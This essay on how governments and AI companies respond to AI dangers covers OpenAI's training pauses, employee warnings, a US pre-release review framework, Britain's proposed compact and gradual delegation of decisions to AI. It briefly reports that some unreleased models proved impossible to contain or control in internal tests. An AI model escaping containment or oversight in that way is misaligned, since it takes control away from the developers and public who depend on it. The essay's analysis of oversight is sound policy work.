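The eleven-day pause was OpenAI's second in three months. The first came in July, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. The company expects to "hit pause" again. Repeated pauses are a reasonable way to learn from failures, provided that each failure is small enough to survive. However, OpenAI decided both when to stop and when to start again. It lost little of its lead or standing against competitors in eleven days, so the pause doesn't show what the company would do if fixing a problem took a year.

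### Employee warnings and calls for a slowdown

Other warnings concern AI development as a whole, or unreleased models. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The report, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), cites more than two dozen sources who think the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. According to Faisal's summary of the report, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (2026), some of the models had proved impossible to contain or control even in internal tests.

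Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Neither company committed to any of the three options in its reply.

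This warning is harder to act on than a car in a closed lane, because a regulator can't easily demand the withdrawal of a model when it can't identify the model and only the developer has the evidence.

The companies' leaders had given a more public warning in September. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development through coordination among companies and governments, including authoritarian ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported pacing development, but some other leaders resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

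One part of the plan has moved quickly. Amodei wanted companies to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to it. By 15 October, six METR staff had such access at Anthropic. This is progress, but the access lets evaluators report a danger without giving them the power to stop it.

### The voluntary American framework

In June a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. An October analysis on the legal website Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government has created one in practice. It cites the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's decision to limit the first release of GPT-5.6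 at the government's request.

So the government has more power than the word "voluntary" suggests, but it hasn't said clearly when it will use that power. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. A check before release may also miss a model that a company never releases, and not releasing a model is one of the options employees are debating.

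President Donald Trump has said that the United States will not be "putting on brakes", because he wants to keep its lead over China. In the same week in September he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Sharing information could give both governments earlier warning, but by itself it doesn't oblige either to act.

### Britain's proposed compact

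Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was already seeking a global AI agreement in September, as Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. On 29 November the directors of the government's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Faisal quotes their letter in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026).

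The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" built around four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office sets out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
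- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail comes closest to addressing the concern about delegation. It doesn't yet specify who must be able to step in, or whether a company is allowed to rely on AI so heavily that stepping in would ruin the business.

Britain will seek an international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces its own dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Seeking the agreement first makes sense if a national law would mostly drive companies elsewhere, but binding rules may then have to wait for countries that disagree. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article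 based on reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

Burnham's announcement also dealt with a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions the previous week. He said its speed and nature suggested AI tools had made it possible, though investigations were still under way. Within days he had ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The attack was a specific event with an identifiable victim, and the prime minister had authority over the departments concerned, whereas he could only ask other countries to negotiate over the broader danger of losing control of AI.

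### An identified system and someone able to stop it

Each of the three quick interventions concerned identified systems belonging to one company, and one body could stop them without anyone else's agreement. The DMV could change a permit, the Commerce Department could use export controls, and OpenAI controlled its own computers. A visible incident preceded two of the three interventions.

| Intervention | Time from trigger to action | Time in force | What remains |
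|---|---|---|---|
| California's freeway ban | 6 days | Since 11 November | The ban |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Trigger not public | 19 days | Models restored |
| OpenAI's pause | Affected run stopped first, wider pause within about 5 days | 11 days | Tighter containment |

The employees' warning and the British proposal lack these advantages. The warning concerns models that outsiders can't identify, and the proposal needs the consent of many governments. The American framework involves a government that can act alone, but so far it has used that power only on particular models. Speed of onset doesn't explain the difference well, since Waymo's problem built up over six months and California still acted within a week of the latest incident.

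None of the three interventions aimed to reduce people's reliance on AI permanently. Waymo's cars can return once the company shows that they handle roadworks, Anthropic's models came back after a review, and OpenAI resumed training with better containment. If the fixes work, the roads will be safer, but people will also have more reason to trust the systems, so a successful response to an incident can speed up delegation.

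### A shift spread across thousands of firms

A gradual transfer of decisions would be much harder to stop in this way. Suppose 10,000 firms each hand another 2% of their important decisions to AI every year. After 25 years AI makes half of those decisions, but each firm has handed over only about one in 600 a month. No month stands out, and each handover may benefit the firm that makes it.

Incidents may still occur. A bank's AI might wrongly refuse thousands of good loans, and a regulator could order the bank to fix it. But that would correct a fault in one system, while the harm in gradual disempowerment can come from systems that work as intended. As AI performs better, there are also fewer incidents to prompt a response.

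The number of firms is also a problem. A regulator that took six days per firm, as California did with Waymo, would need about 164 years to get through 10,000 firms. A general rule would be far quicker, but a legislature would have to pass it, and the rule would have to define which decisions people must keep. As with emissions limits, firms and countries that complied could lose out to those that didn't.

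The best counterargument is that thousands of firms may depend on only a few AI suppliers. If all 10,000 firms used one of five models, a government could reach every firm through five companies. The June withdrawal shows that this power is real, and a government could use it to limit what AI may decide or to require that customers can switch it off.

But withdrawing a model doesn't by itself return decisions to people, because customers can switch to another company's model or to one they have downloaded. If a government withdrew all the leading models at once, firms would need staff who could still do the work. After twenty years of automation they might have none, and a nineteen-day withdrawal like the one in 2026, which was an inconvenience, could stop hospitals and banks from functioning. Control over suppliers is therefore most useful early, before anyone urgently needs it.

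### The dispute among AI company leaders

In November the leaders of the AI companies argued about a more deliberate transfer of power to AI. Mills's Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand some decision-making to superintelligent AI. It contrasted this view with those of Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes the two warning against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

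Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He also said that AI may need limits on recursive self-improvement. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused rival chief executives of using slogans, and that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, which had cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. His reply did not address those remarks.

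In public, Amodei, Altman and Wang all want people to stay in charge. The employees' reported view is the exception, but it isn't company policy, since Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The more useful disagreement is about what people should stay in charge of. Amodei distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

The distinction between delegating tasks to AI and being governed by it is sensible for a single task, but it gives little protection against a slow loss of control. The managers in Critch's production web hand over one task after another without ever letting AI govern anyone, so a law against government by AI would not stop them. AI companies are already delegating a great deal in this way. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September, and OpenAI valued its research agents' use that month at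 roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

The figures show that leaders who sincerely oppose a handover to AI can oversee rapid delegation to it without seeing any contradiction. People could still be in control of both companies, because a company can review code that AI has written, and Anthropic's engineers may still choose what to build.

### What a handful of cases can measure

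These events can't show how often people respond successfully to dangers from AI. Even if all three quick interventions count as successes, and they were a random sample of independent cases, the true success rate could easily be far below 100%. At a rate of 37%, three successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time:

0.37³ ≈ 0.05

These cases were also not a random sample, because a ban or a pause makes the news, while a fault that nobody notices goes unreported. The count of successes also depends on whether success means acting before anyone was hurt, as California did with its ban, or fixing the fault, which Waymo's earlier pause and recall failed to do.

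Counting the slower cases as failures would be equally wrong. The Axios report on employees is eleven days old, and Britain does not take over the G20 presidency until next year. Countries took two years to go from the first IPCC report to a climate treaty, and the treaty alone did not stop emissions from rising. Public opposition of the kind Jedlička describes could also make governments move faster.

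A better estimate would start from a list of dangerous faults, compiled without regard to whether anyone responded, and count the faults that people corrected in time. Mandatory incident reports could supply part of this list, but they would miss a gradual transfer of decisions to AI in which no single step counted as an incident.
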